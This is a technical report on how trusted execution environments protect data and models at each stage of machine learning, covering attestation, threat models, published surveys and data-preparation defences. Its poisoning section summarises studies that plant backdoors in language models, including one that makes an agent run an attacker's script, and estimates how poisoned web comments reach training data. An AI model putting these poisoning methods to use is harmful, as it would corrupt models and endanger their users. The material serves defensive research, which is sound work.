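# Trusted execution environments across the machine learning lifecycle: what existing work protects and what it leaves exposed

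## What a trusted execution environment guarantees, and the stages of machine learning

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. It shields the code and data inside it from the machine's operator and from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, which is the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. A TEE can also prove to a remote party which software it started with. The industry calls computing inside TEEs "confidential computing". Simple TEEs have long been common in phones, and cloud providers now rent out whole virtual machines and graphics processors with this kind of protection. TEEs suit machine learning because it often combines one party's data, another's model and a third's computers.

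### Why data needs protection while in use

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (in storage), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in processing). Encryption protects the first two well. But a processor normally works on unencrypted values, so to run a patient's scan through a model, it must hold both the scan and the model's weights unencrypted. A cloud provider can therefore read the memory of any ordinary virtual machine it runs, as the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). Providers respond with background checks, access audits and network segmentation, but these measures rely on the provider keeping its promises and don't remove its technical ability to read the data.

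Some cryptographic methods avoid decryption altogether. Homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted values, and secure multi-party computation divides the work so that no participant sees the whole data. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) put the overhead of both methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them too slow for interactive use of models with billions of parameters. A TEE is faster because it decrypts the data, but it does so only inside the chip, and the data owner can first check what software will receive them.

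The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms, defines a TEE by three properties in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Data confidentiality means that unauthorised parties cannot view data in use inside the TEE. Data integrity means that they cannot add, remove or alter that data, and code integrity means the same for the running code. Integrity matters as much as confidentiality for machine learning because it lets a remote user trust that the host ran the intended computation. Typical homomorphic encryption does not provide this assurance by itself.

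A trusted execution environment does not guarantee that its code stays secret. As ANSSI notes, the processor has to start from a program it can read, so the host can read that program too. Developers usually work around this by starting with a small public program that later fetches the secret parts in encrypted form. A model owner can deliver proprietary weights in the same way.

### From isolation to the release of a key

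AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, is a good worked example. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain it from the hardware up in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai. They say other chip makers' equivalents differ mostly in names and firmware details.

Protection begins with memory encryption. A small separate processor on the AMD chip, the Secure Processor, generates a random key for each virtual machine. Circuits in the memory controller encrypt data the virtual machine writes to its private main memory and decrypt data it reads back. The data are therefore unencrypted only in the chip's registers and caches. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine, assigns it memory and handles its input and output, but never holds the key.

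Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. The hypervisor maps each address the virtual machine uses to a physical page of memory, so it could restore an old encrypted page or swap in a different one, and the virtual machine would compute on stale or wrong data. SEV-SNP counters this with a table that records, for every physical page, which virtual machine owns it, at which address it belongs, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. Suppose a virtual machine keeps a model's weights at address A, and the hypervisor redirects A to another page. To make the new page look legitimate, the hypervisor must assign it to the virtual machine, but the hardware clears the "accepted" mark whenever a page is assigned. The next read of A then causes a fault instead of returning a wrong value, and the virtual machine should shut down.

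These mechanisms protect whatever is running. They do not tell a distant customer what that is, and this is the purpose of measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the input changes. While the virtual machine loads, the Secure Processor builds the fingerprint page by page:

dᵢ₊₁ = H(dᵢ, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

H is the hash function SHA-384, and dᵢ is the fingerprint so far. Each step uses the previous result, so loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses gives a different final value. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and its start-up files and settings, and the processor's initial state. It does not cover disks the machine mounts later or anything it downloads, including training data and model weights that arrive in these ways,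 unless the measured software hashes them.

Remote attestation carries the measurement to the customer. Take a hospital that wants to run a diagnostic model over its scans on a rented machine. With the checks that Asad and colleagues describe, the exchange can run as follows:

1. The hospital's verifier sends a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
2. The software inside the TEE creates a fresh key pair for an encrypted channel. It hashes the public key together with the random number and gives the result to the Secure Processor.
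3. The Secure Processor writes a report of about one kilobyte. The report holds the measurement, the firmware versions, launch settings such as whether debugging is on, and the hash from the software. The Secure Processor signs it with a key that it derives from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture.
4. The verifier obtains AMD's certificates for that chip, confirms that they lead back to AMD's root key and that AMD has not revoked them, and checks the signature.
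5. A valid signature shows only that genuine AMD hardware wrote the report. The verifier therefore compares the contents with what it expects: the right measurement, debugging off, recent enough firmware, and a hash that matches both the number it sent and the public key it received.
6. If everything matches, the hospital's key server sends the decryption key for the scans through the encrypted channel. That channel ends inside the TEE, so the host can carry the traffic but cannot read it.

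*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard names for the roles in this exchange. The TEE is the attester, the party that appraises the report is the verifier, and the party that acts on the result, here the key server, is the relying party. In one of its use cases, a manufacturer ships an encrypted model inside its devices and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation.

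The key server keeps data from a misconfigured or fake machine by withholding the key. A customer who only switches on a confidential virtual machine gets the encryption but not this protection. The consortium's later guide, *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), says that such a set-up does not meet the definition of confidential computing. Many customers use the cloud provider's own key service, and ANSSI warns that they are then trusting the provider again.

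Attestation has limits even when every check succeeds. The verifier must know the correct measurement in advance, which requires a build process that produces identical bytes every time; a different timestamp in one file changes the measurement. A program with a backdoor still gets a valid report, because the measurement only identifies the software. The measurement is also taken at launch, so it does not reveal whether an attacker has broken into the program since. In October 2025, ANSSI found that no cloud offering of confidential virtual machines let customers attest the full chain from firmware to application, partly because providers insert their own start-up firmware, which customers often cannot inspect.

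### The main designs

Chip makers have drawn the protected boundary in different places. Intel's SGX, which dates from 2015, protects part of a single program, called an enclave. Its advantage is a small trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. However, developers must decide which variables to protect and rewrite the program around that choice, and Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* that a mistake can leak those variables to the host. Some frameworks avoid the rewriting by running an entire existing program inside an enclave, but this brings back much of the code that SGX was meant to leave out.

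AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA put the boundary around a whole virtual machine. Existing software runs unchanged, but the guest operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a confidential AI system, attributes the move away from SGX to its slower performance, its limited compatibility and the difficulty of developing for it. Intel has dropped SGX from its newer personal-computer chips but keeps it on Xeon servers.

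Arm TrustZone, an older design, divides a chip into a normal world and one secure world. It is the most widespread TEE on mobile devices. ANSSI does not count it as confidential computing because it does not provide remote attestation of the running code, though developers can add a form of attestation in firmware. A confidential GPU extends a confidential virtual machine's protection to the GPU's memory and the link between the CPU and GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks reports from both chips.

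Most of the sizes below come from Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi's 2022 survey, *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*. The last column leaves out the processor, which has to be trusted in every design.

| Design | What it isolates | Protected memory | Trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program or part of one | About 128 MB in the first version; up to 512 GB or 1 TB on recent Xeon servers | Small if the enclave holds only selected code; large if it holds a whole application |
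| Arm TrustZone | One secure world per chip | Typically 16 to 64 MB | Small: firmware and a secure-world kernel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Up to the machine's available memory | Large: guest operating system and firmware |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The virtual machine's private memory | Large: guest operating system and firmware |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine (a "realm") | Up to the machine's available memory | Guest kernel, firmware and a realm manager |
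| Confidential GPU | GPU memory and computation, and the link to the processor | The GPU's own memory | The GPU and its firmware, on top of the confidential virtual machine |

The memory column explains much of the research history. A language model with eight billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs about 16 GB for its weights alone, more than a hundred times what the first SGX chips could protect. Researchers using those chips or TrustZone had to use small models or leave part of the model outside protected memory. The labels "small" and "large" in the last column are rough. Arm's realm manager alone adds more than 20,000 lines of code, according to *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026). Arm CCA is also the least available of the six. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) reports that no production cloud offered it as of early 2026.

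### The standard threat model

TEE designers assume a software attacker who controls the host's operating system, its hypervisor and every device that a virtual machine communicates with. This attacker can also read and write any ordinary memory, and pause, copy or move the virtual machine. The attacker could be a rogue administrator, an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, another customer who has escaped from a neighbouring virtual machine or, for a phone, the phone's owner. The TEE should keep its contents secret from all of them and make tampering detectable.

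TEE threat models usually exclude denial of service, because whoever controls the machine's power can always turn it off. They also usually exclude flaws in the protected program. A TEE isolates the program from the rest of the system, but an attacker can still exploit a bug by sending malicious input, as on any other computer. Users also have to trust the chip maker.

A third, less obvious exclusion is side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing, power use or memory access patterns, that let an observer infer secrets without reading them. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that performs one operation for each 0 in a secret key and two for each 1. Someone monitoring the processor's power use can then infer the key bit by bit. The programmer can prevent this by adding a dummy operation for every 0, but each such leak needs its own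 remedy, and some lie in the hardware.

Sources differ more on whether physical attacks are in scope. The consortium's 2022 analysis includes basic ones, such as listening in on the memory bus, and excludes only long or invasive attacks on the chip. ANSSI reports that vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards TEEs that run with very little overhead and give up resistance to physical attack.

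The exclusion matters to cloud customers because the company that runs the hypervisor normally also owns the building. Asad and colleagues acknowledge the awkward result that the customer distrusts this company as operator of the software but trusts it as keeper of the hardware. They still see a benefit because the customer trusts a short, explicit list of parties instead of the provider's entire software stack and staff. ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence, but advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their provider to choose another provider or use their own hardware. The primer describes what the design is meant to guarantee, while ANSSI's assessment also takes into account ten years in which researchers regularly bypassed the products. The guarantee is worth having for customers mainly worried about a curious employee or a compromised hypervisor,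 but those who expect the provider itself to attack should follow ANSSI's advice.

### The stages of machine learning and the parties to them

A machine learning model passes through several stages, and the data and the model may change hands between them. Mo and colleagues count four stages and treat evaluation as the end of training. This report counts five, with evaluation as a separate stage, because the people who want a trustworthy test result are often not the people who trained the model.

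Data preparation comes first: people collect examples, label them where necessary, remove bad records, and set some aside for testing. In training, an algorithm searches for the parameters θ (the weights) of a function f that turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x) close to the true answer y. It measures the error with a loss ℓ and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it:

θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(y, f_θ(x))

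The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. Evaluation then tests the finished model on the examples set aside. Once deployed for inference, the model makes predictions on new inputs, on a server or on a user's device. Later updates retrain the model, or only its last layers, on newer data.

Four parties take part. The data owner supplies the examples or inputs, the model owner holds the rights to the weights, the host runs the computation, and the user acts on the predictions. One organisation may fill several of these roles, and if it fills all of them, there is no trust problem for a TEE to solve. Otherwise, who distrusts whom depends on the arrangement. When a hospital sends scans to another company's model in a public cloud, the hospital fears that the host will read the scans, the model owner fears that the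 host will copy the weights, and the doctors need to know that the right model produced the results. When a developer ships a model inside a phone app, the phone's owner is the host. The data never leave their owner, so only the model needs protecting.

When a model is trained on a rented server, the finished weights carry information about the training data, so the data owner has reason to care who receives them. The same issue arises in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updated weights to a central server. The server may try to infer private facts from those updates. It also cannot see whether each participant trained honestly.

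Five attacks recur in research on these arrangements. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves, for instance by planting a trigger that the attacker can use after deployment. Membership inference is using a model to find out whether a given record was in its training data. Attribute inference is working out a private characteristic of the people whose data was used in training, such as a medical condition. Data reconstruction is recovering original data from a model, its gradients or its intermediate values. Model stealing is copying a model's weights or behaviour without permission. An attacker can copy the behaviour by sending the model many queries and training an imitation on the answers.

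The attacks differ in the access they need. Data reconstruction almost always requires access to the weights or gradients (white-box access), which a TEE can deny to the host. Membership inference and copying a model's behaviour usually require only the model's answers (black-box access), which a deployed model has to give to someone.

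## Which stages the published surveys cover

Published surveys of TEEs for machine learning concentrate on two of the five stages, training and deployment for inference. Several describe data preparation as a weakness but list almost no systems that protect it, and the surveys include only a handful of examples for evaluation and later updates. The best evidence for this is the survey by Mo and colleagues, first posted in 2022 and revised in 2024, which lists 38 systems and records whether each one supports training and which attacks it is meant to stop.

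### Protection on servers and on users' devices

Mo and colleagues divide the systems by type of host machine. When the host is a server offering training or inference as a service, the TEE has to hide the customer's data from the server's operator, and also the model if an outside company owns it. The operator may own the model only for inference, because a newly trained model carries information about the customer's data.

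The other kind of host is a client, such as a phone. It may run somebody else's model, adapt that model to its own data, or train it and send the result back to a shared model, as in federated learning. On a client, the TEE protects only the model, both as commercial property and for the privacy of the people whose data was used in earlier training rounds.

The scheme works well for classifying who distrusts whom, but it has no obvious category for someone who only prepares a dataset or only tests a finished model. The survey's discussion goes beyond the systems it lists, with a separate part on integrity that treats data preparation as an input the TEE cannot control.

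The first ten systems in the list, which run up to 2019, all protect servers. Client-side systems first appear in 2020, and many of the later systems include GPUs or other accelerators.

### A recount by stage and by attack

Of the 38 systems, 17 support training and 21 support inference only. The table below counts the attacks the survey assigns to each group. Nineteen systems have a code for all confidentiality attacks, so the table counts each of them once in each of the first four rows. Model poisoning, in the fifth row, means tampering with the model or its updates rather than the training data.

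| Attack | Systems that support training (17) | Inference-only systems (21) | All systems (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reconstruction | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Attribute inference | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Membership inference | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Model stealing | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Model poisoning | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Data poisoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The legend of the original table includes a code for data poisoning, but no system is marked with it, which means that none of the listed training systems defends against poisoned data. The legend has no code for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small calculated changes that make a model predict wrongly, although the survey calls them the best-known attack on integrity. Both attacks use data that the protected program is supposed to accept.

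The other rows also need careful reading. Twenty systems are listed as protecting against membership inference, even though the attack usually needs only a model's answers. This is mostly because of who the attacker is assumed to be. In 17 of the 19 systems with the "all" code, only one party needs protection, typically a customer who sends data to a server and gets the results back. The host sees neither the data nor the results, so it has no information to use in the attack. The code does not rule out an attack by the model's users.

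The remaining two systems with that code are for federated learning, where every participant may receive the final model. Mo and colleagues write that defending against all the confidentiality attacks is very difficult in such a case, which is hard to reconcile with the code they gave these two systems. They also apply the model-poisoning code loosely, giving it to eleven systems that do no training. For those systems, it can only mean that the host cannot tamper with the weights or the computation unnoticed.

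A column that records only whether a system supports training does not show the less common stages. One inference-only entry, labelled "Fair. Audit", lets a regulator check a company's model for fairness inside an SGX enclave, which makes it an evaluation system. Another entry, Deluminator, lists auditing among its features, but it tracks how information flows through software and does not test models. PoUL, listed as a training entry, proves that particular records' influence has been removed from a trained model (unlearning). It belongs with later updates, as do DarkneTZ and TrustFL, which the survey classes as on-device personalisation. By main purpose, none of the 38 systems is for data preparation, 14 are for training, one is for evaluation, 20 are for deployment and three are for later updates.

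The focus on inference is partly due to its lower memory use. Training has to keep gradients and every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them, while inference can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it. The survey lists "conducting inference instead of training" among the practical ways to fit a model into a small TEE.

These counts cover only the systems in the survey, and the proportions in the whole field may differ. Mo and colleagues do not say how they searched for systems or chose which to include. The complete absence of data-preparation systems is harder to explain by selection, since they looked for such work and report that research on stages other than training and inference is "vastly missing".

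### Why the overhead figures do not compare

The list also gives a performance figure for most systems, but according to a note under the table, these figures should not be compared because the experiments had different settings. They range from 1–3% extra time for an early SGX system to a slowdown of 16 to 172 times for a TrustZone system that works with mobile GPUs. Eight entries show a speed-up instead.

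The main trouble is that researchers use different baselines. Some compare their system with an ordinary processor, others with an unprotected GPU, and others with the same model running entirely inside SGX. In a hypothetical case, a model needs 1 second on a GPU, 10 seconds on an ordinary processor and 40 seconds inside SGX. A new system that needs 5 seconds is then eight times as fast as SGX, twice as fast as the ordinary processor and five times slower than the GPU. All three comparisons are correct, and a paper may report whichever one is usual in its field.

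The systems also differ in how much they protect. DarkneTZ reports an overhead of 3–10%, but it places only some of a model's layers inside the TEE. Chiron, at 4–20%, runs training inside enclaves and has codes for every confidentiality attack and for model poisoning. There is no standard measure of protection to compare with these overheads. According to the survey, developers usually argue for their system's security in a written analysis instead.

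### What the other surveys look at

*Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier survey, reviews more than 140 works, mostly on SGX in the cloud and TrustZone on devices. It focuses on the system around the computation. It classifies attacks on protected programs, such as side channels, and the defences against each. It then groups the arrangements among mutually distrustful parties into four scenarios and identifies what each party needs. The last part covers engineering, including how to split data into smaller batches and how to move large software frameworks into a TEE.

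Duy and colleagues treat the training program as an asset alongside the data and the model. A data owner therefore needs the program not to leak the data while it runs, and the finished model not to reveal the data afterwards. A TEE helps with the first. For the second, they point to differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record changes the result by much. Their diagram of the machine learning workflow begins with data collection, but the computations they consider protecting are training and inference. They also leave out attacks that aim to corrupt a model's behaviour.

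Zobaed and Salehi (2023), in *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning*, organise the subject by location. They follow sensitive data from a user's device, through small computers nearby (the "edge"), to the cloud, and discuss hardware, system software and applications along the way. One part covers machine learning and includes a table of eight systems, five of which support training.

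All eight systems also appear in the longer list of 38, which allows a check on the coding. The two surveys disagree about whether two of the five training systems protect the integrity of training. Zobaed and Salehi record no integrity protection for Chiron, while Mo and colleagues say it protects against model poisoning. For PPFL, a federated learning system that Mo and Haddadi helped to build, Zobaed and Salehi record integrity protection and Mo and colleagues do not. Whether a system "protects integrity" is evidently a matter of judgement, so small differences in the attack counts above should not carry much weight. The count by stage is more reliable, because the surveys agree on which systems support training.

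The open problems in the edge-to-cloud survey mostly concern the technology itself. They include the need for better definitions of privacy, known weaknesses in SGX, SEV and TrustZone, and anonymous attestation, which would let a machine prove that it has a genuine TEE without revealing which machine it is.

Two surveys cover more than TEEs. One of them, Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, reviews privacy technologies for AI in general and sorts them by whether they remove, hide or withhold private information. It covers three phases: data preprocessing, model building and model serving. In a short subsection on TEEs, Oualha notes that all or part of a training or inference task can run inside one. A comparison of techniques rates hardware-based approaches as high in privacy and cost, with little loss of accuracy, and assigns them to training and inference. The survey also covers data preparation, through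 techniques such as anonymisation, and unlearning, but does not apply TEEs to either.

*Confidential Computing Techniques in Neural Network Training and Inference*, published in the *Chinese Journal of Computers* in April 2026, covers training and inference. It discusses SGX, AMD SEV and NVIDIA's GPU extensions alongside homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation, and compares the available frameworks. It concludes that no existing solution fully balances efficiency, security and generality.

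*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) is the fullest treatment of GPUs. Wang and Oswald classify GPU TEE designs by what each secures: the driver software, the data on the GPU, or the separation between programs. They discuss these designs alongside known attacks on GPUs and processor TEEs. Most designs depend on a processor TEE to guard the GPU's driver, so a weakness in one can expose the other. Machine learning is the main reason people want such hardware, but the survey focuses on the hardware and is not organized by lifecycle stage. Wang and Oswald consider the risks of extending TEEs to GPUs still uncertain.

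The most recent shift is towards AI agents, which use a language model to plan tasks, call outside tools and keep a memory between sessions. Forough and colleagues surveyed TEEs for such agents in May 2026. They were stricter about method than the earlier surveys, describing how they searched for papers and crediting a system with a security goal only if one of its mechanisms directly serves that goal. Under this rule, none of the seven systems in their main comparison fully provides freshness (assurance that evidence and results are not replays of old ones) or resistance to side channels. The three systems built for ordinary language-model inference also do not protect tool calls or messages between agents.

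The survey covers only the deployment stage, since an agent is a deployed model with other components attached. A model poisoned during training passes attestation, just as a backdoored program does, and the survey leaves the defence to controls outside the TEE, such as records of how a model was fine-tuned.

The August 2026 version of *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* approaches the subject from blockchains. It has separate sections on securing training pipelines and inference pipelines, and it briefly discusses where data come from. A trusted execution environment can show that a program fetched its data from a particular website, but not that the data were correct.

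The table below compares the surveys across the five stages, based on each survey's stated scope and the systems it lists. "Yes" means that the survey covers TEE protection for that stage.

| Survey | Data preparation | Training | Evaluation | Deployment | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duy and colleagues | Part of the workflow, but not of the protection | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mo and colleagues | Discussed as a gap; no systems | 14 systems | 1 system | 20 systems | 3 systems |
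| Zobaed and Salehi | Brief mention of preprocessing on the device | 5 systems | No | 3 systems | No |
| Wang and Oswald | No | Only as a GPU workload | No | Only as a GPU workload | No |
| Oualha | Other techniques only | Yes, briefly | No | Yes, briefly | Unlearning, without TEEs |
| *Confidential Computing Techniques in Neural Network Training and Inference* | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Forough and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, for agents | No |

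### The case against single-stage protection

Mo and colleagues noticed this pattern in earlier surveys. They fault one by Liu and colleagues for considering only encryption and similar methods, not hardware protection. Duy's survey and a 2023 survey by Babar and Hasan do cover TEEs, but Mo and colleagues say that neither examined the complete pipeline. As a result, they say, these surveys may leave out both the input data, which always start outside the TEE, and the software that connects the TEE to the machine learning computation.

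The first complaint is hard to sustain against Duy and colleagues, who devote a whole part of their survey to engineering and discuss several software layers for running programs in SGX. The second is fair, though it also partly applies to the critics, who analyse the input problem at length but have no system to list in that column.

They conclude that existing work secures only "the confidentiality and integrity of that specific stage", meaning training or inference. They call protecting data preparation a priority and suggest combining TEE checks with digital signatures on the data. They warn that work on training and inference alone could be wasted. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) interpret the survey the same way. They cite it as a review of 38 works on training and inference, and name the unprotected lifecycle as the gap their framework is meant to fill.

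The survey gives two reasons for the gap, one of which is now more dated than the other. The more dated reason is that TEEs are too small to hold the whole process. That was true of the hardware on the list: 31 of the 38 systems use SGX, TrustZone or both, while only one uses AMD SEV-SNP and one Arm CCA. None uses Intel TDX or NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, although the survey describes the first of these GPUs, the H100, and predicts that such hardware will help. It mentions large language models only as examples of how big and opaque models have become. It doesn't report the overhead of running one on a confidential GPU, and its remarks on memory describe older machines.

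The other reason is that different organisations run different stages and do not trust each other, which larger TEEs do not change. Mo and colleagues argue that protecting the full pipeline needs several TEEs, in different places and from different chip makers, and a service that can verify all of them. They do not work out how evidence from one stage should reach the next. Without that evidence, a company that trains a model inside a working TEE still has to trust the dataset supplier's claims about what the data contains.

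## Protecting data collection and preparation

Developers collect data from sensors, customers, contractors or the public web, and they label, filter and split it before training. For a language model, a program called a tokenizer then converts the text into numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word (a token).

A TEE around the training step does not check how the data was collected or prepared. *ExclaveFL* (2024), a paper on federated learning, points out that the TEE's launch measurement identifies the training program but not the files the program reads afterwards. The attestation report is therefore equally valid whether the training data is clean or poisoned.

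### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase (the trigger) sets off. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

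The team counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team also fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

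In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor more dangerous than gibberish, one that makes an AI agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the initial training text, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. With poison at 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, the model with 4 billion parameters issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. With only 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the figure was 1.4%, in a single training run. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, and an attacker who wants a behaviour more complicated than gibberish, which is fairly easy to teach, probably needs many more.

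The attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for text posted as comments on web pages:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)
= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which is feasible with automated commenting. The estimate comes from a simulation that favors the attacker by assuming they can post on every page with a comment system. The filters removed most pages whether or not they contained poison. Of the pages with ordinary comments, 7.2% passed, compared with 5.5% of those with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

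The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after clean training, while Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less of it. The attacks are different enough that both results may hold.

### Signing data at the sensor

For images and measurements, protection can begin inside the device that records them. In most phones and cameras, the sensor sends its pixels to the processor without encryption or authentication, and an attacker can use a commercially available adapter to feed in a fabricated video instead. Software that signs the result would then certify a fake, a problem that Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, calls "garbage in, gospel out". Jang proposes this sequence:

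1. The sensor and the processor authenticate each other, which shuts out substitute devices.
2. The sensor encrypts each frame and adds an authentication code and a sequence number, so that the processor can detect altered or replayed frames.
3. A TEE on the processor decrypts and checks the frames and converts them into an ordinary image file.
4. The TEE signs a record with a key that never leaves it. The record contains a hash of the pixels, the device's identity, and the time and place of capture.

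Anyone who receives the image can check which device took it and whether anybody has changed it since. This protection has to start at the sensor, but many designs start later. According to a comparison in *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026), one system that signs measurements inside Arm TrustZone first moves them across the device unencrypted. *SensorGuard-RV* instead encrypts each reading in a dedicated controller next to the sensor. Its prototype delivers about 19,000 accelerometer readings a second, but is estimated to use three times as much power as the unprotected version.

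Signing a sensor reading does not protect against manipulation of the physical quantity being measured. If someone holds a lighter to a thermometer, the device will correctly sign a misleading temperature. Faulty signing software is another risk. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack used a flaw in a camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon decided to revoke every authenticity certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. A TEE running the same flawed function would also have signed the picture.

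### Hashing a dataset before handing it over

Most training text does not come from a sensor, but its supplier can still compute and sign a hash of the finished dataset. The training software hashes the files it receives and stops if the result differs from the signed hash. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) applies such checks to the data and all the training software, and repeats them during training if the data arrive as a stream. If the check runs inside a TEE, the host cannot skip it without being detected.

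A matching hash proves that the data have not changed since the supplier hashed them, but it proves nothing about what happened to them before that. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) has a TEE hash a participant's dataset at the outset and check it again later, but acknowledges that tampering before the first hash may corrupt the training data.

Authenticating the contributors has a similar limit. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes CalTrain, an SGX system for joint training. Each contributor encrypts its records with its own key, and the enclave discards any record that fails authentication. This keeps out outsiders' records, but a registered contributor can still submit poisoned ones. Spoczynski and colleagues also use hashes and signatures to keep provenance records across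 the lifecycle.

### Filtering and preprocessing inside a TEE

The supplier's hash stops matching as soon as a filter deletes a record or a tokenizer converts the text. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) identifies this gap between raw and processed data and says that provenance records alone do not close it. A TEE can close it by running the preparation program and signing a report that links the program to its input and output:

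report = Sign(H(program), H(raw data), H(prepared data), random number)

*PAL*M* (2026) describes an SGX system that measures inputs and outputs in this way, for example when it computes statistics about a dataset. The attestation report proves that a particular program turned one dataset into the other, so a buyer can confirm that nobody skipped the deduplication step. It doesn't show that the filter was any good. It also doesn't show that the host supplied all the raw data, unless the buyer already knows the hash of the full collection.

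Preparation inside a TEE also protects confidentiality. In CalTrain, the enclave has to rotate, flip and distort the images to add variety, because the server has no access to the unencrypted images. *Privacy-Preserving Data Quality Assessment for Time-Series IoT Sensors* (2025) lets an outside assessor judge a dataset without seeing it. The owner uploads the data, the assessor uploads a configuration file, and an enclave produces the quality reports. The paper warns that enclave hardware limits the size of the dataset, though this matters less on newer machines. *Polars inside Intel SGX2 Enclaves* (2026) cites an overhead of roughly 1.5 to 2 times for a well-configured database on recent SGX hardware.

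People who contribute data from their own devices may want a guarantee about how it will be used before they upload it. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), each device encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the permitted processing steps. A key service, itself inside a TEE, gives decryption keys only to programs allowed by the policy. The system produces anonymous statistics, but a developer could use the same mechanism to control which programs prepare a training set.

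### Clean rooms for pooled data

A clean room is a shared TEE in which several owners combine their data without revealing it to one another. Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* runs database queries this way. Each query needs approval from every owner whose data it uses, and each owner lists the columns that queries may read. A query can also set a minimum number of rows and drop small groups from its results, which makes individuals harder to identify. As of June 2026, the analytics service was in limited preview, and Microsoft told customers not to use it in production.

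Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, criticise this service for guarding only the outer boundary. They write that all the components inside appear able to see one another's data, and that participants can later change the rules by vote. Their alternative puts each participant's code in a separate sandbox within one confidential virtual machine. A manifest lists the participants, the permitted data channels and the authorised outputs. The attestation report covers this manifest, which nobody can change while the machine runs. The slowdown ranged from negligible to about twofold, depending on how a program used memory.

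*Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens* (Kruger and Georg, 2026) controls access more narrowly. Data owners issue blockchain tokens, each giving an analyst the right to run one specific open-source program on the pooled data.

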